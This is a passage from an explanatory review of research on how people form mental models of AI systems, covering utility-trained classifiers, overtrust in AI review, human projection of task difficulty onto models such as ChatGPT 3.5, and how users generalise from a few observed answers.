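Bansal and colleagues tested whether developers could put this into practice. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log-loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct answer a low probability. The researchers trained classifiers in this way, then trained them further to maximise the team's expected utility. They used a linear model and a small neural network on six datasets. Two were artificial, and the others concerned German loans, American credit risk (FICO), criminal reoffending and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). Instead of recruiting people, the researchers assumed a person with a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for whom overriding is always worth 0.5.

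The team's result is measured in two ways. Empirical utility adds up the payoffs the team would actually receive. Expected utility replaces the payoff of each accepted recommendation with (1 + β)h − β, where h is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer.

Further training raised expected utility in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, usually with some loss of accuracy. Empirical utility fell in 9 of the 12, including all 8 that used real data. For the linear model on MIMIC, expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but accuracy fell from 0.881 to 0.877 and empirical utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

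The clearest success was on Scenario1, an artificial dataset built to resemble the paper's opening illustration. The linear model's accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693, while empirical utility rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The paper's text says expected utility rose from 0.524 to 0.606, a gain of 0.082, but three of its tables give a gain of 0.102. The tables agree, so 0.102 is the better figure to use. Bansal's dissertation reprints both figures.

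Bansal and colleagues tested whether the two measures diverged because training had failed to find the best classifier. They reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier, but the mismatch remained. They still prefer expected utility as a guide to decisions under uncertainty, and argue that it favors classifiers with calibrated confidence.

Some of the reported gains, however, may come from higher stated confidence rather than better decisions. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of some group of patients and states 80% confidence in each recommendation. Accepting these recommendations yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per patient, more than the 0.5 from overriding. But the expected-utility formula gives each correct recommendation 0.6 and each wrong one −0.6, which averages 0.36. If the stated confidence rose to 100%, the score would rise to 0.6 even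 though the decisions stayed the same. The retrained classifiers did make more high-confidence recommendations.

The original linear classifier for FICO was 73% accurate and earned the team 0.575 in actual payoffs, so the person was better off with it than working alone, which would earn 0.5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the classifier made the team worse, because its expected utility was 0.487. After further training it was always uncertain, so the person did everything herself and the team's expected utility rose to 0.5.

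The researchers also searched the two-feature datasets for classifiers with the highest empirical utility. On new data, these beat the standard classifier in four of the six cases, but by at most 0.007 on real data. The experiments therefore support the argument mainly on artificial data. The answer to the title question is "No" in the paper's abstract, but Bansal softened it to "not necessarily" in his dissertation, which fits these results better.

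*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) reports a clearer reversal using a different model of the person. The simulated person follows her own judgment when she is confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's recommendation with a probability equal to how often the AI agrees with her on the cases where she is confident. So the more often the AI disagrees with her on those cases, the less likely she is to accept its advice when she is unsure, even if that advice is good.

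This simulated person classified pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. She was right 65.1% of the time on her own.

| What the AI was trained for | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreement with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
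| The team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Agreement and accuracy, with two specialised AIs | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The AI trained for the team was 4.9 points less accurate than the standard one, yet its team did 1.8 points better. The simulated person came to trust the AI trained for agreement without good reason, and that team did worse than the person alone. However, the best team had the most accurate system, which switched between two specialised AIs, using whichever was more confident. Amin and colleagues stopped training the individual AIs early, at about human level, so that the person could still contribute. They based the person's accuracy and confidence on 4,644 judgments from a pilot study, but they assumed the rule for how the person gains and loses trust.

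### Overrating the AI

A person's mental model of an AI also affects how carefully she checks work that she does not reject outright. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a worker who has C hours to spend on projects. She spends t₀ hours setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and she reviews the result for t hours. She cannot tell in advance which results are wrong, so she spends the same time reviewing each one.

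The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale, a measure of its size and computing power, and α describes how well scale translates into success at this kind of task. If the AI fails, the worker repairs its work with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project fails only if both of them fail, so the expected number of successes is

R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C/(t + t₀).

Longer reviews make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects. The best review time, t, satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs + t) and falls as the AI improves. Once αs reaches ln(1 + t₀), the worker should stop reviewing.

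Qi and Wang assume that the worker can observe s, for example from the model's version or price, but has to guess α. If she guesses too high, she reviews too little. The table applies their formulas to a worker who has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. When she overrates the AI, she believes α is twice its true value.

| AI's true success rate | Rate she believes when overrating it | Successes with an accurate belief | Successes when overrating it |
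|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 33% | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| 29% | 50% | 38.2 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 75% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A worker with an accurate belief benefits from every improvement. The worker who overrates the AI gains at first, but when its success rate rises from 18% to 29%, her output falls below what she would have achieved without AI. At that point she has stopped reviewing, so she completes 100 projects and 71 fail. Her output recovers as the AI improves further. When it succeeds half the time, skipping the review is the right policy, so her mistaken belief no longer does harm.

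Qi and Wang prove that this dip always occurs if the worker overrates the AI severely enough, and that the threshold depends on the setup time. A worker who underrates the AI spends too long on each review, but her output never falls as the AI improves. If the firm pays for each use of the AI, a worker who overrates it costs the firm more because she starts too many projects. Mild underrating can even raise profit, since the worker has no reason of her own to limit her use of the AI and would otherwise review less than the firm would like.

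These results are theoretical, and Qi and Wang leave experiments with people to future work. The worker in their theory loses only time when a project fails, whereas a lawyer who files an invented citation may face a penalty. She also never corrects her belief about the AI. Qi and Wang defend this assumption by noting that tasks vary, that new AI models arrive quickly, and that people often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. They cite as motivation a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster but took 19% longer. The developers overrated the tools, but they spent more time on each task, whereas the worker in the theory spends less.

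### When the more accurate AI is better

The first premise assumes that a person must either accept the AI's answer or override it. If she can instead weigh the AI's evidence together with her own, she can benefit from the AI even when she cannot predict its errors. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving the person and the AI each a set of clues, some of which they may share. If she combines the clues perfectly, the team is never less accurate than either member. By the paper's formula, a doctor who is right 85% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time would reach about 95% together if they shared no clues. The 90.0% for AI A is therefore a limit only for a doctor who must accept or override its answer without weighing the evidence. To exceed that limit, she would have to study every patient herself.

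A more accurate AI can also weaken the team when a person counts the same evidence twice. This happens if the AI relies on clues she already has and she treats its advice as independent. Suppose the same doctor already has all of the AI's clues and trusts it fully. As the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to about 73%, the team's accuracy falls from 85.0% to 83.6%, and it recovers only as the AI improves further. The effect is small even in this extreme case. Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Neither model was in the range where assistance does harm. The participants gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone would have outperformed the team, as the AI alone does in many measured human-AI teams.

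The second premise matters less when people can check an answer quickly. Bansal points out that a person who can see at once that a recommendation is wrong does not need to predict the error. The premise matters more when people also choose which tasks to give the AI, since they may then give a more capable AI tasks that it does badly.

Errors that are easier to learn help the team only if the person can do better than the AI on some group of cases that she can recognise. If B were more accurate than the doctor in every such group, a − p would always be negative and she could do no better than accept everything. B's team would then be right 86% of the time, and A would be the better choice. In the example, A already outperforms her everywhere and still makes the weaker team, so the choice depends on whether B, the less accurate AI, has a weakness that she can find and make up for.

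A large enough gain in accuracy also makes A the better choice. If A were right 98% of the time, a doctor who always accepted its answer would do better than one who understood B perfectly. If the doctor recognised only half of B's difficult group, A would need to exceed only 91.8%. Counting the doctor's effort as before, A would need about 93.6% to match B with a doctor who recognised the whole group. The argument is therefore strongest when the two AIs are similarly accurate.

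Reliable confidence ratings for each case could replace a learned mental model. Suppose A marked 160 patients as doubtful and all 100 of its errors were among them. The doctor would override A for those patients and reach 97.6%, the same as with B, without learning any pattern. A would have been right about 60 of these patients and B about only 20 of its difficult group, but she overrides both groups, so A's extra accuracy does not improve the team's result. Calibration alone would not be enough. If A gave every recommendation 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor still could not tell which ones to override.

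People also have to respond well to the warning. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

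## Judging an AI as if difficulty meant the same for it as for people

A doctor who has used a classifier for months can base her mental model on the errors she has seen. Someone who has seen only a few of an AI's answers has to guess where it will fail, and an obvious guess is that it fails where people do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this human projection, the assumption that whatever predicts human success, such as a task's difficulty for people, also predicts the AI's success.

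Judging an AI by what people find difficult is misleading when the AI is jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use this word for AI models that perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and stresses that a model may also answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. He cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made them worse at others that seemed similar. People can therefore misjudge an AI by assuming that it shares their sense of which tasks are difficult or which are alike.

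### The ability model

People often judge one another as if each person had a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux call this the ability model. Suppose a teacher has a new student who is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics, and she knows how often each kind of student solves each kind of problem.

| Problem | Strong students who solve it | Weak students who solve it |
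|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 80% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% |
| Hard | 40% | 10% |

If the student fails an easy problem, he is probably weak, because weak students fail such problems five times as often as strong ones (20% against 4%). Failing a hard problem is weaker evidence, since 60% of strong students and 90% of weak ones fail it. Passing the hard problem is stronger evidence than passing the easy one, because nearly everyone passes the easy one, but a strong student is four times as likely as a weak one to pass the hard one. Applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to these ratios gives the beliefs below.

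| What the teacher has seen | Chance that the student is strong | Expected success on a medium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| He failed an easy problem | 17% | 47% |
| He failed a hard problem | 40% | 56% |
| He passed an easy problem | 55% | 62% |
| He passed a hard problem | 80% | 72% |

In general terms, the chance of success p(θ, δ) rises with ability θ and falls with difficulty δ. The model also requires that success on a harder task be stronger evidence of high ability, and that failure on an easier task be stronger evidence of low ability. (The paper's formula for failures has its inequality sign the wrong way round, but its predictions follow the version given here.)

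The model describes people fairly well within one subject. Many standardised tests use it to estimate students' proficiency, and someone who can solve hard equations has usually mastered the arithmetic they involve. It works less well when different people are good at different things, because it ranks everyone on a single scale of ability. It can also mislead when the observer misjudges what is easy. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a non-native speaker whose basic grammar mistakes make others think, wrongly, that he is poorly educated.

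Projection applies this kind of mistake to AI. The paper writes the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for the AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. This formula follows if people start from human difficulty and then adjust for whatever they know about the AI. The less reliable their information about the AI, the higher λ should be, so some projection may be a sensible response to ignorance.

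Judging an AI by what people find difficult can mislead. Suppose an AI solves 82% of problems, whether people find them easy, medium or hard. If a teacher sees it fail an easy problem and judges it as she would a student, she will expect it to solve only 47% of medium problems. It will still solve 82% of them, and she should have learned no more from that failure than from a failure on a hard problem.

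An AI can have such a profile because it can succeed at a task without mastering the steps a person would need. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied small neural networks on an artificial task with two layers, in which the upper layer used sums computed in the lower one. Networks trained on the upper layer were almost perfect on ordinary inputs but failed on some that the researchers had constructed, partly because they had learned the lower layer unevenly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, and that people's intuitions about how an AI will do from one task to the next are therefore badly wrong.

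### School mathematics and ChatGPT 3.5

Dreyfuss and Raux measured projection with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. These adults answered 67% correctly on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly but did worse than people on the easiest problems. Its performance was uncorrelated with human difficulty, with about one problem in five wrong at every level. None of the human test-takers showed this pattern.

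The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Participants solved each problem themselves and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered it correctly. For every additional 10% of people who failed a problem, their estimates fell by about 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

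Participants predicted, on average, that ChatGPT would solve 80% of the problems, which was very close to its true score. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the most difficult ones. It did about equally well on both, so they would have relied on it too much for easy problems and too little for hard ones.

The slope for ChatGPT is about half the slope for people, perhaps because participants thought of ChatGPT much as they would of a person who is very good at mathematics. Someone who thinks highly of a test-taker expects success even on hard problems, which flattens the slope. Among participants who predicted other people's performance, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. The flatter slope therefore does not show that participants projected only half of human difficulty onto ChatGPT.

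In the next part of the experiment, participants saw one of ChatGPT's results and revised their prediction for a different problem. As the ability model predicts, they raised it more when ChatGPT had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one, and lowered it more when it had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. The estimated difference between a problem that everybody solves and one that 80% of people fail was about 13 points after a success but only 6 after a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that part of the larger effect may have a simpler explanation. The problems participants had to predict were all hard, so seeing ChatGPT solve another hard problem may have raised their predictions just because the two problems were alike.

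Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a mistake. Most users know little about how an AI works, so human performance is a reasonable starting point for predicting how well it will perform. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the false inferences but would need many more observations.

### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing use

Dreyfuss and Raux show that strong projection can stop people from learning from an AI's results that their initial beliefs about it were wrong. They analyse a firm that has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, and can assign each kind to either people or an AI. The firm knows how able people are, but learns about the AI only from the tasks it assigns to the AI.

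In an experiment that tested the theory, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy is to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would give a success rate of 72% if the two kinds were equally common. Using the AI for everything would give 66%, and using people for everything would give about 51%.

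Suppose the firm starts with the best policy but projects fully, meaning it believes one level of ability determines the AI's success on both kinds of problem. It sees the AI solve 66% of the hard problems, where people solve 23%, and concludes that the AI is much more able than people. In a simple version of the ability model, greater ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, so the firm would expect the AI to solve about 96% of the easy problems. It therefore gives the AI those as well.

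The AI then solves only 66% of the easy problems. But the firm looks for a single level of ability that explains both results, and the best fit implies that the AI solves about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. Both rates are higher than people's, so the firm keeps using the AI for everything. If the firm had tried the AI only on easy problems, it would have compared the AI's 66% with people's 78%, inferred that the AI was less able than people, and expected it to solve only about 14% of the hard problems. It would have stopped using the AI and so received no evidence that could change its mind.

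Under full projection, then, the firm never settles on using the AI for only one of the two tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux prove this using an equilibrium concept in which a decision is stable if it is the best one given the firm's beliefs and those beliefs best explain its results. They also show that if the AI improves gradually, a firm that projects adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

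A real firm would probably notice that its AI solved 66% of the easy problems rather than 90%. The theory rules this out by assuming that the firm never questions the ability model itself. Whether people are this stubborn has to be tested.

### Humanlike presentation

In the experiment, participants chose a person or the AI to solve each of 60 problems. Thirty were easy and had blue borders, and thirty were hard and had green borders. After each choice, participants saw whether the person or AI they chose had succeeded. Finally, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

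Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people project human difficulty onto an AI more when it seems more human. For some participants, they called the AI "Morgan", gave it a humanlike logo, and made its sample answers appear as if someone were typing them. For the others, they described the AI as a "black box" and avoided human references. In the final decision, 34% of the participants who had worked with Morgan used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. The best choice, using the AI only for hard problems, was less common with Morgan (55% against 73%).

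These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, participants given the black-box description also showed less over-adoption, but they did not make the best choice more often. The researchers suspected that many participants had misjudged which colour was harder, so they told the second sample that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. The black-box description also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI. Those lower expectations account for part of the difference in over-adoption, but a significant effect remained after the researchers controlled for them.

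The description seems to have changed how people generalised as well as how much they expected. Participants who thought Morgan was good at one kind of problem tended to think it was good at the other, but in the black-box group the two beliefs were uncorrelated by the end.

Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants chose to use the AI for only one kind of problem. According to the theory, someone who projects fully will never settle on that choice. Most people therefore seem able to give up projection when the evidence is plentiful and the two kinds of task are clearly labelled, as they were here with coloured borders. Tasks outside the laboratory are rarely labelled so clearly.

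Designers have reasons to make an AI seem human. People tend to trust machines with human features more, and a user may find such an AI easier to work with because she can treat it as she would a person. But if these features lead her to expect humanlike errors, they help her predict the AI only if it does make such errors.

### Errors no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a chatbot called Dewey, which answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a user's question with a list of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so Dewey's typical error is to display a good answer to a question the user didn't ask.

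Some of these errors seem more understandable than others. If asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents rated the two answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable.

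The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable errors for about half of the participants and unreasonable errors for the rest. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Unreasonable errors also lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than reasonable ones did. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, a difference of only about nine people.

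The experiment shows clearly that the kind of error affects people's choices, but the parents may not have been wrong to respond as they did. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an unreasonable error is no more informative about Dewey's quality than a reasonable one, because Dewey measures similarity differently from people and users find its answers very useful overall. However, the parents had seen only five answers and did not know how Dewey matched questions. A recommendation of baby food to someone who asked about car seats could well have been a sign of poor matching.

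### Seeing a whole pattern of errors

A later experiment found that people were much less sensitive to whether an AI's errors fell on easy or hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, which included one, three or five errors. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

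Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this procedure, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid $0.25 if she ignores risk and effort.

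Errors reduced reliance, but not by much. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Between one error and five, the tool's observed success rate fell from 90% to 50%. If participants expected the same rate for themselves, the value of using the tool would fall by $0.20, but bids fell by only $0.06. One possible reason is that participants had to write their own instructions, so their success did not depend on the tool alone. People may also revise their beliefs too little. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment with 240 participants, found that they changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy less than Bayes' rule prescribes.

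Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise, so the true difference could be about three cents, which is as large as the effect of two additional errors. Two secondary results also went in the expected direction. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams became less positive about what AI could do for them. In an exploratory analysis of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams led to lower bids than five errors on hard ones.

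This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, but the ability model gives little reason to expect a difference here. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result, whereas everyone in the diagram study saw the same ten tasks. A tool that failed on the easy tasks had therefore succeeded on the hard ones, which counts strongly in its favour. In the teacher's example, a student who fails an easy problem and passes a hard one has the same 44% chance of being strong as one who does the reverse. The two patterns are equally good evidence about ability whenever being strong multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, as it does in that example.

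The patterns differ greatly in how surprising they are. The teacher would see about 2% of new students fail an easy task but succeed at a hard one, and about 65% succeed at the easy task but fail the hard one. Anthis and colleagues had expected such surprise to matter because participants who felt less able to predict the tool would bid less to be safe. They now propose distinguishing two properties of an AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the AI can and cannot do.

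A pocket calculator is very unlike a person, yet people know what it can do and use it without hesitation. Users need fewer observations to understand an AI whose pattern of errors matches their expectations, but they can also learn an unexpected pattern if it is easy to notice or they have enough experience. In the diagram study, both patterns of errors followed the complexity of the diagrams, so they may have been about equally clear. This also fits the delegation game, where the AI's pattern was unexpected but the colours made it easy to see, and most participants chose well.

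Clarity depends on much the same things as the learnability of an error boundary, since a short, regular rule is easier to notice. Alignment also depends on the user's prior expectations, which Marvin's assembly line largely excluded. Some StarCraft players rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail that way, which suggests that misalignment can slow learning even when someone states the rule. Anthis and colleagues did not vary clarity, but they suggest doing so by linking errors to something users rarely notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect this to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

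### One general ability, and less comparison with oneself

Human projection combines the belief that a single ability lies behind the AI's performance with the belief that tasks are difficult for the AI in the same order as for people. Kelly and colleagues tested something close to each belief in an experiment where 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was similar to the human partners'.

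Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who learned the true scores after every set adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, but even after 16 sets they rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues then fitted item response models to these estimates. Test designers use such models to work out abilities and difficulties from scores. Here the scores were the ones participants expected, so the results describe the abilities and difficulties that participants had in mind. For both kinds of partner, a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than one with a single ability. But participants expected the AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. If they thought it was good at one topic, they tended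 to think it was good at the others, even after seeing results that showed otherwise. Similarly, in the experiment on belief updating, people's expectations of an AI on a new task depended on their experience with it on earlier, unrelated tasks.

The belief in a single ability therefore seems, if anything, stronger for AI than for people. Dreyfuss and Raux note that this belief may still have limits, citing evidence from Vafa and colleagues that people generalise about an AI's ability from mathematics to physics but not to literature.

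The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Kelly and colleagues compared three ways participants might use their view of themselves to judge a partner. Participants might expect the partner to have the same ability and find the same questions hard, expect a different ability but the same difficulties, or judge the partner separately on both. Participants' judgments of human partners best fitted a different ability with the same difficulties. Their judgments of the AI best fitted separate judgments on both, though only slightly better than the same difficulties. When participants without feedback thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their expectations of another person but hardly changed them for the AI.

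This is evidence against strong projection, at least if that means people assume an AI struggles where they do. It does not contradict the slope of −0.32, because people may think a question is hard for people in general without having found it hard themselves, and because averaging over 12 questions hides much of the variation in difficulty. In both experiments, people took difficulty into account much less when judging an AI than when judging a person.

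### How far current models follow human difficulty

How far users can reasonably project human difficulty onto an AI depends on the AI. The flat profile of ChatGPT 3.5 is now a historical result, and Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as an illustration, not as a claim about later models. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that models do worse where people do, but with many exceptions.

*RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions and compared their accuracy with difficulty ratings made for people. The correlation was −0.52, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that accuracy always falls as rated difficulty rises. *HUME* (2025) compared the scores of people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language that tested their understanding of texts. The correlation was 0.52 overall and 0.47 for GPT-5. These figures are rough because there were only 19 combinations,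 and they apply to kinds of task, not individual questions.

*The Shared Word* (2026) compared models with people on individual Dutch word puzzles, each judged by three people. Models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more of the three got right, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest recent models, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three missed. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single reason for its success. Someone who expected the model to fail wherever people fail would have made little use of it on the puzzles where it could help most.

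A task's difficulty for people can also be unrelated to its difficulty for an AI. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results on language models that grade pupils' short written answers. It found no relationship between how well models' grades matched human grades and how well human graders agreed with one another. Models sometimes had trouble with questions that people graded consistently, perhaps because of children's spelling. However, human graders may disagree because a question or marking guide is ambiguous, so their disagreement is not the same as difficulty.

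If these correlations hold more widely, a user who ignored human difficulty entirely would now be wrong too. In mathematics, she should expect somewhat more errors on harder questions, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did. But the correlation is only moderate, so the model still fails many questions that people find easy, and she cannot safely skip checking those. Asking the model which questions are difficult may not help much either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' difficulty ratings diverged from students' actual results, that larger models were not reliably better, and that models had little insight into their own limitations.

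## From a few observed answers to beliefs about other tasks

Users decide which tasks to give a general-purpose language model, often after trying it on only a handful of questions. How useful it is to them depends on its abilities and on how accurately they have guessed those abilities.

### When the user chooses the questions

Developers usually test a classifier on a fixed set of cases that resemble its future work. Let p(x) be the share of cases that are of kind x, f(x) the AI's answer, and t(x, f(x)) the quality of that answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The classifier's performance is its average accuracy:

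Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)).

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that this sum can mislead when people choose the questions. They replace p(x) with h(x|f), the human deployment distribution, which describes the questions that people give to a particular model f. Its performance in use is then

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

Suppose a language model summarises meeting notes well 90% of the time but writes a good reply to a client's email only 50% of the time. It would score 70% on a test with equal numbers of each task. But a business owner who uses it only for summaries would get good results 90% of the time, and one who uses it only for emails would get them 50% of the time.

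Vafa and colleagues assume that people choose which questions to give a model based on whether they believe it will answer correctly. A user might give the model every question x for which her belief that it will be right, b(x|f), exceeds some threshold. She cannot test it on every question, so she generalises from the answers she has seen. The human generalization function, b(x|x′,f), is her belief that the model will answer question x correctly after she has seen its answer to another question, x′. The definition does not specify how she forms this belief, and human projection is one possible explanation.

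### How a model that can do more can serve its user worse

One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question the other does. On any fixed test, the dominant model scores at least as well. Vafa and colleagues use an example from arithmetic and calculus to show that the dominant model can score worse when people choose the questions.

Suppose there are 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. A narrow model can do only the arithmetic. A broader model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. A user correctly concludes that the narrow model is good only for arithmetic. But after seeing the broader model solve some multivariable problems, she wrongly assumes it can do all three.

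| | Narrow model | Broader model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | Not used | 100 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Not used | 100 right |
| Accuracy on the questions it receives | 100% | 67% |
| Value if a wrong answer costs as much as c right ones earn | 100 | 200 − 100c |

The broader model is less accurate in use, but it gives the user 100 more correct answers. Whether she is worse off with it depends on c. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a right one does good (c = 0.5), the broader model is worth 150 to her and the narrow one 100. The two are worth the same at c = 1, and the broader model is worth less above that. At c = 3 it is worth −100, so she would have done better without any AI.

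This calculation assumes that the questions she keeps from the narrow model go unanswered and are worth nothing. She might instead answer them herself. The broader model gets half of the 200 calculus questions right, so if we ignore her effort, it makes her worse off whenever she would get more than half right, whatever the value of c.

The reversal also requires her to overestimate the model's overall accuracy on calculus. Suppose she cannot tell the two kinds of calculus question apart but knows that the model gets half of them right. Using it for these questions is worth 100 − 100c, so she should use it only if c is below 1. If she follows this rule and would otherwise leave the questions unanswered, she never does worse with the broader model than with the narrow one. Not knowing exactly which questions a model gets wrong is therefore less dangerous than overestimating how many it gets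 right.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible for any two models where one dominates the other, provided that the better one makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets at least one question right. In the proof, the user gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. Because the proof allows any choice of questions, however perverse, it does not show that reversals are common. In the argument about two classifiers, the set of patients was fixed, and each classifier was right about some patients that the other misjudged. Here the better model is at least as good on every question, so the harm comes entirely from the choice of questions.

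### What people conclude from one answer

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples online. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two language-model benchmarks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

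For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. For example, people saw no reason to revise their view of a model's arithmetic because it correctly answered a question about a television sitcom. After each of seven stages, the researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's questions from the pairs it rated highest.

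They then tested BERT on 492 further pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that had changed most people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT rated the first higher about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60%. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that a program can learn from the wording of the questions. But the 81% probably overstates how well BERT would do on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose the test pairs from the extremes of its earlier predictions. GPT-4 scored only 64%, but it was given just ten examples, compared with more than 18,000 for BERT.

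Errors seem to affect beliefs more than successes do. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability that a person would revise her belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in the survey. The difference between the two probabilities is more informative than their levels, which are probably too high because BERT had learned mainly from pairs that the researchers selected as likely to change beliefs.

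Some predictions also depended on how hard the questions seemed. If a model correctly answered a basic question about colour, people were unlikely to change their expectations for a complex chemistry question, but they were more likely to change them if it got the colour question wrong. One participant explained that they changed their mind because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

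Some of these inferences were badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, an openly available language model from 2023, correctly calculated an economic quantity from income and spending figures. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a plain arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

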